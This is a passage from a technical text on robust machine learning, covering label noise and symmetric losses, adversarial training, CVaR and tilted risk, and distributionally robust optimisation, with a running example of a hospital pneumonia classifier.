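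MAE belongs to a family called symmetric losses, for which there is a guarantee. A loss is symmetric if, for any prediction, its values over all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant $C$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell(h(x), i) = C$$

For MAE the sum is always $2K-2$, while for cross-entropy it varies with the prediction. Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, take the expected loss on the noisy labels and substitute the constant for the sum, which gives

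$$R_\eta(h) = \left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right) R(h) + \frac{C\eta}{K-1}.$$

The noisy risk is a straight-line function of the clean risk $R(h)$. As long as $\eta < (K-1)/K$, the line slopes upwards and the same model minimises both. The method therefore tolerates any error rate below 50% with two classes, or below 90% with ten. However, when the slope is shallow, the learner needs a much larger sample to tell two models apart. With ten classes and 80% noise, the slope is only 1/9, so two models that differ by 9 percentage points in clean error differ by 1 point on the noisy data.

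Real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. A radiologist, for example, is more likely to confuse two similar diseases than two unrelated ones. For noise that depends on the true class, the result of Ghosh and colleagues requires three further conditions. Each wrong label must be less likely than the right one, the loss for any one label must not exceed $C/(K-1)$, and the best model must have a clean risk of zero. The last condition will usually fail in diagnosis because of aleatoric uncertainty.

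*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows both the benefit and the limits of MAE. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the training labels made wrong at random. A network trained with cross-entropy got 69.7% of clean test images right, against 84.3% with MAE. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, MAE reached only 16.7% even with correct labels, while cross-entropy reached 77.3%. An untrained network gives each of a hundred labels a probability of about 1%, so at first nearly every example is in the top row of the table, where MAE gives the network very little to learn from.

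Lemire Paquin and colleagues largely repair this by mixing MAE with another symmetric loss that is linear in the scores and keeps its gradient. Their mixture scored 88.2% on the noisy CIFAR-10 and 74.0% on the clean CIFAR-100. When they instead changed 40% of labels to those of similar classes, the mixture's lead over cross-entropy shrank to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, and it did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. Plain MAE fell to 58.7% on CIFAR-10, well below cross-entropy's 75.4%. Ghosh and colleagues had found MAE ahead under class-dependent noise, but they drew their error rates at random, which probably harms MAE less than confusion between similar classes.

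If the hospital knows how often its labels are wrong, it can correct the loss directly. Let $a$ be the share of sick patients recorded as healthy and $b$ the share of healthy patients recorded as sick, and write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for the loss of a prediction against the labels "sick" and "healthy". The corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_1 - a\,\ell_0}{1-a-b}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_0 - b\,\ell_1}{1-a-b}.$$

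Averaged over the labelling errors, the corrected losses equal the losses on the true labels. For example, suppose radiologists miss 20% of pneumonias and never report a false one. A patient recorded as sick then gets the loss $1.25\,\ell_1 - 0.25\,\ell_0$, and a patient recorded as healthy gets $\ell_0$. Among 100 sick patients, 80 have the right label and 20 the wrong one, so the total is $80(1.25\,\ell_1 - 0.25\,\ell_0) + 20\,\ell_0 = 100\,\ell_1$. Natarajan and colleagues proposed this approach for two classes in 2013. The error rates $a$ and $b$ are hard to find, and when they add up to nearly 1, the division magnifies chance fluctuations in the sample. The correction is also right only on average, so it does not limit how much a single mislabelled record can affect the result.

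The choice between these methods affects the 4.8% threshold. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that training with such a loss on noisy labels leads to the probabilities of the noisy labels. If radiologists miss 20% of pneumonias, a patient with a true probability of 5.5% gets a forecast of 4.4%, and the hospital wrongly sends the patient home. MAE does not solve this, because for two classes its expected value is linear in the forecast. The best forecast is therefore 0 whenever the true probability is below 50%, and a patient at 10% gets the same forecast as one at 0.1%. Multiplying MAE by 20 for sick patients would move its cut-off, but the losses for the two labels would no longer add up to a constant, so the guarantee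 against label noise would no longer hold. A hospital that wants to account for unequal costs and protect against bad labels would do better with corrected losses, if it can estimate the label error rates.

### Perturbed inputs

Inputs can be wrong too, by accident or because an attacker has altered them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear rule's weights all have size 0.01, and an attacker can change each number by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Random changes of that size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.02. If the attacker chooses the signs so that every change pushes the score in the harmful direction, it moves by about 0.96. Neural networks have a similar weakness to changes that a person can barely see.

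Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training input with the largest loss within a small region around it:

$$\min_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \max_{\|v_i\| \le r} \; \ell(h(x_i + v_i),\, y_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the change to the $i$-th input and $r$ is the largest change allowed. Finding the inner maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so the training program searches for a change that gives a high loss. It finds the small change to the input that would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, moves the input back if it has left the allowed region, and repeats this a few times. It then updates the network as usual, using the altered input. The search makes training several times slower. It may also miss the worst point in the region, so a model can do well against the attacks used in training and still fail against a stronger one.

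RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. In its 2020 edition, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under attack. An adversarially trained model from 2018 scored 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.4% under attacks with changes of up to 8/255. On unaltered images, they were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a related architecture, and 7.9 points less accurate when Bunzel kept only exact matches. The most robust model scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack.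 On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the most robust model scored 78.8%, and 62.1% against changes half as large. The newest of these models dates from 2024.

Even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack, and tests can overestimate robustness. On CIFAR-100, one leading model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 44.78% accuracy under the standard attacks, but a stronger attack lowers this to 42.25%.

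Losing several points on ordinary patients is hard for a hospital to justify unless someone is likely to tamper with the images. The small region does not contain every image a new scanner might produce, and Bunzel cautions that robustness to other kinds of change may look different. (Wasserstein ambiguity sets extend the idea from shifting single inputs to shifting a whole distribution.) The method also assumes that every point in the region has the same correct label. If $r$ is large enough to erase a faint shadow on the lung, the network will learn to call a clear lung diseased.

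### When a large loss could be an error or a hazard

Huber loss and MAE limit the influence of examples that the model gets badly wrong. A designer worried about rare harm wants to emphasise large losses instead. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), for instance, averages only the worst fraction of losses, and adversarial training looks for the largest loss it can find near each input. The choice of approach depends on what the designer assumes is causing the large losses.

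In a simulation in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), one input had an extra effect on the outcome in only 5% of cases. Training that emphasised large losses lowered the loss at the 90th percentile but slightly raised the average loss. The simulated outcomes contained very little noise, so the large losses came from the rare cases. The result can be quite different when the data contain outliers, which often lead to poor performance and unstable training, according to *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023).

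The loss value alone cannot separate wrong labels from correctly labelled hard cases. If the model gives a recorded "sick" label a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy is 4.6, whether a clerk mislabelled a healthy patient or an implant hides a real pneumonia. Suppose 10,000 X-rays include 300 with wrong labels and 50 with such implants, and these 350 have the largest losses. In the ordinary average loss, wrong labels make up 3% of the examples and implant cases 0.5%. If the hospital trains only on the 5% of X-rays with the largest losses, these shares rise to 60% and 10%. If it instead removes the 3% with the largest losses as probable errors, and the two kinds are randomly mixed among the 350, it discards about 43 of the 50 implant cases.

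*DORO* (2021) tries to do both. At each training step it drops a chosen fraction of the examples with the largest losses and applies a tail-weighted objective to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) reports that, in DORO's experiments, tail-weighted training without this filter became unstable when outliers were present. But filtering this way assumes that the hardest examples are probably errors, and the designer must guess how many there are. A hazard that is rarer than the dropped fraction can disappear from training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) begins a more formal treatment, seeking error guarantees for training data that contain outliers.

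Better detection of wrong labels would help. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tested detectors that score how far each label can be trusted, on data where some classes were rare. The ordinary detectors disproportionately removed correctly labelled examples of the rare classes. Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, largely corrected this on the benchmark. But rare classes only stand in for rare hazards, and an implant that appears within a common class could still look mislabelled.

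The hospital could instead ask a radiologist to reread the 350 X-rays with the largest losses. That would correct most of the 300 labels and keep the implant cases, for 3.5% of the work of rereading everything. It would miss wrong labels that the model has learned to reproduce, because their losses are small.

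## Weighting the worst outcomes instead of the average

ERM minimises mean loss, so slightly better answers for many patients can offset a disastrous answer for one. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which investors use to measure extreme portfolio losses, limits this offsetting by averaging only the largest losses.

### The mean of the worst losses

Let $L$ be a model's loss on a randomly drawn patient, and let $\tau$ be the share of outcomes that the designer counts as the tail. The value-at-risk, $\text{VaR}_\tau(L)$, is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\tau$. CVaR averages it over all levels up to $\tau$:

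$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \text{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

With $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary risk, and as $\tau$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the largest possible loss. For a sample of $m$ losses, sorted so that $L^{(1)}$ is the largest, the estimate is the mean of the top $k$, where $k$ is $\tau m$ rounded up:

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\tau = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L^{(i)}$$

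With 10,000 X-rays and $\tau = 0.05$, that is the mean of the 500 largest losses. The two models in the table have the same mean loss on ten patients, so ERM ranks them equally, but model A has the lighter tail.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1 (eight patients), 6 (two) | 0 (four patients), 1 (four), 3 (one), 13 (one) |
| Mean loss | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR at $\tau = 0.5$ | 3 | 3.8 |
| CVaR at $\tau = 0.2$ | 6 | 8 |
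| CVaR at $\tau = 0.1$ | 6 | 13 |

Sorting is awkward in training, because the patients in the tail change whenever the model does. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published an equivalent formula that replaces the sorting with a threshold $v$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \min_{v}\left\{v + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-v)_+\big]\right\}$$

Here $(L-v)_+$ is the excess of the loss over $v$, or zero if there is none. For model B at $\tau = 0.2$, a threshold of 0 gives $0 + 2/0.2 = 10$. A threshold of 2 leaves excesses of 1 and 11, which average 1.2 over the ten patients, giving $2 + 1.2/0.2 = 8$. A threshold of 5 gives 9. The minimum is 8, as in the table, and setting $v$ to the value-at-risk always attains the minimum. A designer can therefore minimise over the model and the threshold together. If the loss is convex in the model's weights, the CVaR objective is convex too.

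When a system earns rewards, the worst outcomes are those with the lowest rewards. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning generative models to raise the mean of their lowest rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

### One training step

The gradient of CVaR is the average gradient of the losses in the tail. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025) turn this into a simple procedure in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*. Suppose $\tau = 0.05$ and the training program draws a batch of 100 X-rays. It computes all 100 losses with the current model and takes the fifth largest as the threshold. It then averages the gradients of the five X-rays at or above the threshold and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers those five losses. The other 95 X-rays affect the step only by helping to set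 the threshold. In the next batch, a different kind of X-ray may make up the worst five, because the model has changed.

A tiny change in one loss can move an X-ray into or out of the worst five. To smooth this, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, give each example a weight that rises gradually with its loss $\ell_i$:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell_i/v - 1)}}$$

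With $\beta = 10$, a loss 20% above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88 and a loss 20% below it gets 0.12. A very large $\beta$ brings back the abrupt selection, while a $\beta$ near zero weights all examples about equally, as ERM does.

### CVaR as protection against reweighting

CVaR also has a dual form, which describes it as a worst case over distributions:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \sup\left\{\mathbb{E}_S[L] \,:\, \frac{dS}{dP} \le \frac{1}{\tau}\right\}$$

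The supremum covers every distribution $S$ that makes no event more than $1/\tau$ times as probable as it is under $P$. In the table, each patient starts with a weight of 0.1, so at $\tau = 0.2$ no weight may exceed 0.5. The worst distribution for model B puts a weight of 0.5 on each of the losses 13 and 3, which again gives 8.

A low CVaR therefore protects against some distribution shifts, and the designer need not know which group of patients will grow. In the earlier example of two hospitals, neither age group became more than three times as common, so $\tau = 1/3$ covers the change. The CVaR of the zero-one loss at that level is 10.8%, a valid but loose limit on the new error rate of 6.8%. (Other sets of distributions lead to other robust objectives.)

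### Exponential tilting

Instead of cutting off a tail, a designer can keep every example and give larger losses exponentially more weight. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proposes minimising

$$\hat R_t(h) = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\,t\,\ell(h(x_i),\,y_i)}\right).$$

As $t$ approaches 0, this tilted loss approaches the average, and as $t$ grows without limit, it approaches the maximum. In the table's example, model A has a mean loss of 2 and a maximum of 6, and its tilted loss is 2.2 at $t = 0.1$ and 4.4 at $t = 1$. Model B has a maximum loss of 13, and its tilted loss is 3.0 at $t = 0.1$ and 10.7 at $t = 1$. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) points out that the corresponding quantity for a whole distribution is the entropic risk.

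The gradient is a weighted average in which each example's weight is proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. For model B, the patient with a loss of 13 has 10% of the weight in the ordinary average, 27% at $t = 0.1$ and over 99.9% at $t = 1$. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) also allows a negative $t$, which moves the objective towards the smallest loss. Large losses then count for less, which suits data with many wrong labels.

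Choosing $\tau$ is easier than choosing $t$. A $\tau$ of 0.05 means the worst 5% of outcomes, whatever units the losses are in, but a hospital that doubles all its loss values must halve $t$ to keep the same weights.

### Few examples in the tail

At $\tau = 0.01$, only the worst 100 of 10,000 X-rays enter the estimated CVaR. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that the effective sample size is $m\tau$ instead of the number of records, $m$. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, replacing one record can change the estimate by up to $B/(m\tau)$, so at $\tau = 0.01$ one mislabelled X-ray can count a hundred times as much as in the mean. When choosing from a finite class, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m\tau}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. At $\tau = 0.05$, the error is about 4.5 times as large as for the average, and reducing it to the same size takes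 20 times the data.

Differential privacy, Mansouri's main subject, limits how much any one patient's record can affect the result, usually by adding noise. Weighting the worst outcomes also increases the error that privacy adds by a factor of $1/\tau$, because a record in the tail can have $1/\tau$ times the usual influence.

These rates assume an upper limit on the loss. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study heavy-tailed losses, which can be so extreme that their variance is infinite. They assume only that the mean of $L^{1+\lambda}$ is finite for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error is proportional to

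$$\frac{1}{\tau}\, m^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

If $\lambda = 0.5$, halving the bound takes eight times the data instead of the usual four. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

A single observation can reverse the choice between two models, even if one has a clearly lower true CVaR. More data make this less likely but cannot rule it out. A partial remedy is to cap the losses, estimate the objective separately on several blocks of data and take the median. This limits the damage from corrupted records, but the cap also limits the influence of real disasters.

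Training in small batches adds more noise. With a batch of 32 X-rays and $\tau = 0.05$, each step depends on the gradients of two of them. Wang and colleagues' bound on the gradient error is proportional to $1/(\tau\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of samples in the step. Halving $\tau$ therefore doubles the bound, and bringing it back down takes four times as many samples.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits an extreme-value distribution, a curve that describes how far losses go beyond a high threshold, to steady the estimate. The experiment trained networks to reduce losses in the worst 0.1% of outcomes, using either this estimate or the empirical one. Over four runs of 50 passes through the data, the extreme-value version lowered the validation CVaR faster at the start. Four runs are few, and the reported advantage is mainly speed. The method also assumes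 that the largest losses follow the curve fitted to the smaller ones.

### Distorted probabilities

The hospital's 4.8% threshold for flagging pneumonia depends on accurate probabilities, but under CVaR even cross-entropy (log-loss) is no longer a proper scoring rule. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues explain this in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), using the formula for CVaR that includes a loss threshold $v$. Once $v$ is fixed, the model minimises only the expected excess over $v$, so losses below $v$ add nothing to the objective.

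In their example, two outcomes have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and $v$ is 0.5. The outcomes could be that a patient is healthy or has pneumonia.

| Reported probabilities (healthy, sick) | Loss if healthy | Loss if sick | Expected loss | Expected excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
| 0.61, 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.587 | 0.087 |

The true probabilities give the lower expected loss, but the model can raise its loss on the likely outcome to 0.5 without penalty, which lowers its loss on the unlikely one. The best report is therefore about (0.61, 0.39). Moving further would push the loss on the likely outcome above 0.5 and add more penalty than it removed.

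At this threshold, the best forecast is 39% for every patient whose true probability of pneumonia is below 39%. A patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia and another with a 30% chance get the same forecast, and a hospital using the 4.8% threshold would flag both.

Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and for every strictly proper scoring rule, the true probabilities stop being the optimal report whenever the losses of some outcomes, but not all, exceed $v$. With the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome, a threshold of $v = 0.25$ changes the best report from the true probabilities (0.8, 0.2) to about (0.65, 0.35). In practice, $v$ depends on $\tau$ and on the losses of the whole population, so the size of the distortion varies.

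Tilting also distorts probabilities, but a hospital can undo the distortion. When a sufficiently flexible model minimises the tilted cross-entropy, its reported odds equal the true odds raised to the power $1/(1+t)$. At $t = 1$, true odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, so the model reports probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33. The hospital can square the reported odds to recover the true ones. With CVaR, it cannot recover the true odds once many different patients have received the same forecast.

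If the forecast's log-loss measured the harm, the distortion would provide the caution the designer asked for. But a hospital that uses forecasts to choose treatments would do better to train with ordinary cross-entropy and apply its caution when choosing the treatment, much as Elkan recommends for unequal costs.

### Experiments on tail-based training

Mandi and colleagues tested tail-based training on planning problems, where a model predicts costs and a solver picks the plan that has the lowest predicted cost. They measured the regret of each decision, meaning how much more the chosen plan cost than the plan that would have been best in hindsight.

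Measuring regret instead of loss can change which decision looks cautious. In one example, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 5 minutes otherwise. Over the worst 10% of outcomes, A has the lower travel time, 30 minutes against 40. But A is 25 minutes slower than B one time in ten, while B is never more than 10 minutes slower than A, so B has the lower regret over the worst 10% of outcomes.

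The experiments compared training the model on squared prediction error, on a standard substitute for average regret, and on the same substitute with the smooth tail weights. Each run used 800 problems for training, 200 for tuning and 1,000 for testing, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. The problems came from a standard benchmark and a version of it with rare disruptions. In the altered shortest-path problem, for example, some links cost a tenth of the usual amount 80% of the time and three times as much otherwise. The table gives the mean regret over the worst 10% of test problems.

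| Problem | Squared error | Average regret | Tail regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, altered | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack (choosing items within a weight limit), altered | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Portfolio, altered | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path, standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Knapsack, standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

On the altered path and knapsack problems, tail weighting produced less than half the tail regret of training on the average. On the path problem, it beat plain squared error by only 0.29, less than the standard deviation between seeds for either method. It didn't help on the standard data, where tuning usually led to nearly equal weights. Mandi and colleagues built the altered data so that decisions that were good on average would have bad tails, so the experiment doesn't show how often real problems are like that. In a separate test on scheduling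 jobs around electricity prices, tail weighting reduced tail regret by 1.3% on the original data and 4.6% on an altered version.

Classification has a further obstacle. With the zero-one loss, the CVaR of a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input is

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \min\{1,\ \text{error rate}/\tau\}.$$

The CVaR of the zero-one loss is the average loss over the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) points out that ERM already minimises it, because a lower error rate never gives a higher CVaR. If every available model has an error rate above $\tau$, they all have a CVaR of 1, and *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) notes that the criterion cannot then be used to choose between them. Tail weighting can still help in training with cross-entropy, but it cannot achieve a lower zero-one CVaR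 than the best possible ERM classifier.

Zhai and colleagues lower the CVaR by choosing a model at random for each prediction. Suppose five models each get the right answer for 90% of patients, and for every patient at least four of the five are right. Any one of them has a CVaR of 1 at $\tau = 0.1$. With a random choice among the five, no patient has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, and the CVaR falls to 0.2, although the average accuracy is still 90%. In this example a majority vote would be right for every patient, so a hospital would have no reason to choose at random. The problem is harder when most of the models fail on the same patients. Zhai and colleagues train a series of models, giving more weight to cases that earlier ones got wrong, and report better tail performance than deterministic training on four benchmarks.

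### Hazards that the data lack

CVaR describes the tail of a given distribution, which in practice the designer estimates from a sample. If the sample contains no X-ray with the rare implant, the implant adds nothing to the estimated CVaR at any $\tau$. In the dual form, the implant has an estimated probability of zero, which remains zero when multiplied by $1/\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ only moves the estimate towards the largest loss in the sample, so it cannot account for a hazard missing from that sample.

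If a sample of 1,000 includes one implant image, and its loss is among the ten largest, training at $\tau = 0.01$ raises its weight from 0.1% to 10%. CVaR can therefore handle aleatoric uncertainty, where bad outcomes are rare but the data show roughly how often they happen. It does not handle epistemic uncertainty about whether the data include every way things can go wrong. In a driving simulation by Löhr and colleagues, an agent that minimised CVaR took a short cut with about a 27% chance of a crash, as long as its data contained no crash there.

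Designers who can imagine a hazard can add simulated examples of it, and tail weighting will emphasise those examples if their losses are large. To do this for the new scanner, they would need to know roughly what its images will look like.

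## Minimising the worst case over a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single distribution used in ERM with a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the model whose largest risk over that set is smallest. CVaR is the special case where the set contains every reweighting of the data that multiplies no probability by more than $1/\tau$. Other ambiguity sets also contain distributions that assign probability to inputs that do not appear in the data.

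### A game between a learner and an adversary

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the ambiguity set. The DRO objective is

$$\min_{h \in H}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ R_Q(h).$$

This objective describes a game in which the learner picks a model and an imaginary adversary then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ under which that model does worst. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the distribution of the training sample, the adversary has no choice and the objective is ERM. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution over some range of inputs, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst input.

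In the earlier example of two models and a possible new scanner, model A had a risk of 2% with the old scanner and 40% with the new one, and model B had 5% and 8%. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains both scanners, the worst-case risk is 40% for A and 8% for B. DRO therefore selects B, without requiring an estimate of the probability that the scanner changes. If the hospital keeps its old scanner, however, B makes three more errors per hundred patients than A.

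Somebody still has to choose the set. Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mixture in which the new scanner takes at most a share $s$ of the images. The worst cases for A and B are then $2 + 38s$ and $5 + 3s$ per cent, so DRO picks B when $s$ exceeds about 8.6%. The Bayesian engineers switched models at the same figure, but for them it was a probability rather than an upper limit. A limit may be easier to agree on, but the data from the old scanner do not determine it either.

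*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a shop should order when it knows only the mean and variance of demand. His ambiguity set contained every distribution with those two values. Such sets are often too large. For example, demand that is always either 90 or 110, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, yet a few weeks of sales data would be enough to distinguish them. Researchers therefore turned to sets that contain every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the training sample. The effect of these sets depends on how distance is measured.

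### Reweighting what the data contain

An f-divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from $P$ by the factors $dQ/dP$ by which $Q$ multiplies the probabilities under $P$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[f\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$, so two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Setting $f(t) = t\ln t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A divergence ball contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most the radius $r$.

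The adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but for the KL ball an equivalent problem, the dual, has a single unknown number $\lambda$:

$$\sup_{D_{KL}(Q\|P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\right\}$$

With $t = 1/\lambda$, the second term is the tilted loss. KL-based DRO is therefore tilted training in which the radius determines $t$. Each training step adjusts $\lambda$ until the sample with tilted weights has a divergence of exactly $r$ from the original, and then updates the model on the weighted losses.

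The two hospitals with different age mixes show how loose the guarantee can be. The new hospital's mix has a KL divergence of 0.38 from the old one's, so a ball with $r = 0.38$ contains the change. (The earlier figure of 0.33 is the divergence in the other direction, since KL divergence is not symmetric.) A model with 3.6% errors at the old hospital has a worst case of 28.7% in that ball, which the adversary reaches by multiplying the odds of an error by about 11. The true error rate at the new hospital was 6.8%, and the CVaR limit was 10.8%. The KL guarantee is looser because the ball also contains distributions that concentrate on the model's mistakes whatever the patients' ages.

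The KL ball is also too small because, like CVaR, it only reweights what the data contain. No radius brings the missing implant or the new scanner into the set. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that if the true distribution has a density, it lies outside a KL ball around the sample at every radius. Distributions in the ball put probability only on the exact values in the sample, while a distribution with a density gives any exact value a probability of zero.

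### Moving probability to new inputs

A Wasserstein ball uses a different measure of distance, based on the work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Let $c(z, z')$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from example $z$ to example $z'$. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability to move from each place to each other place, and the transport cost is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

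$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\,[c(Z,Z')]$$

When $c$ is an ordinary distance, this is the 1-Wasserstein distance. Suppose four X-rays have average brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a new scanner would make each one brighter by 0.1. The plan with the smallest average distance moves each value by 0.1, so the 1-Wasserstein distance between the old and new values is 0.1. Their KL divergence is infinite, because none of the new values is among the old ones.

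The worst case over a Wasserstein ball around the sample also has a dual. Writing $\ell_h(z)$ for the loss of model $h$ on example $z$,

$$\sup_{W(\hat P, Q)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_h] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda r + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sup_{z}\big[\ell_h(z) - \lambda\, c(z_i, z)\big]\right\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ scales the penalty for moving a training example. The adversary moves each example $z_i$ to the point where the loss minus this penalty is highest. Adversarial training is the special case in which the penalty is zero within a small region around each input and infinite outside it.

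With an ordinary distance, the radius limits how far the examples move on average. A radius of 0.01 allows the adversary to move every image by 0.01, or to move 0.1% of the images by 10. If an X-ray with the rare implant lies within 10 of one without it, the ball contains a distribution in which 0.1% of patients have the implant, even if no one in the sample did. It also contains one in which 0.1% of the images are random static at the same distance, and the adversary will choose the static if it raises the loss more.

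*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) studies sets of distributions that let the adversary both move and reweight examples.

### The link to norm penalties

In linear regression, Wasserstein DRO has a simple form. Suppose the adversary may move the inputs but not the labels, and the average squared distance moved is at most $r^2$. For a model that predicts $\beta^\top x$, the worst-case squared error is

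$$\left(\sqrt{\text{MSE}(\beta)} + r\,\|\beta\|_*\right)^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the sample and $\|\beta\|_*$ is a norm of the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take this known result as their starting point.

With one feature, moving an input by $\Delta_i$ changes the prediction by $\beta\Delta_i$, so these changes in prediction have a root mean square of at most $r|\beta|$. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so the formula is an upper limit. The adversary reaches this limit by moving each input in proportion to the existing error, in the direction that makes the error worse.

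Suppose one model predicts weight from height with a slope of 0.9 kg per cm and a root-mean-square error of 10 kg, and another has a slope of 0.5 kg per cm and an error of 10.5 kg. If heights can move by 2 cm, their worst-case errors are $10 + 2 \times 0.9 = 11.8$ kg and $10.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 11.5$ kg. ERM picks the steeper model and DRO picks the flatter one.

The penalty depends on how one measures movement. With Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is closely related to weight decay. If the distance depends only on the feature that moves furthest, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. For other models, Kuhn and colleagues give a general upper limit on the worst case, equal to the ordinary risk plus $r$ times the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the input moves.

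This qualifies the earlier argument that a complexity penalty does not protect against distribution shift. The penalty in SRM shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but a norm penalty of fixed strength still protects a linear model, though only against limited changes to the inputs that leave the labels unchanged.

### A radius for sampling error

DRO papers use the radius for two purposes, and the word "robust" covers both. Many set it just large enough to cover the difference between the sample and the distribution $P$ that produced it. If the ball around the sample contains $P$, every model's worst-case risk is at least its true risk. The true risk of the model that DRO selects is therefore at most the optimal value of the DRO objective.

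To get this guarantee with probability $1-\delta$, one needs a radius that contains $P$ with that probability. For data with $d$ dimensions whose extreme values are rare enough, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) restates the classical choice, which for large samples is

$$r_m = \left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\, m}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

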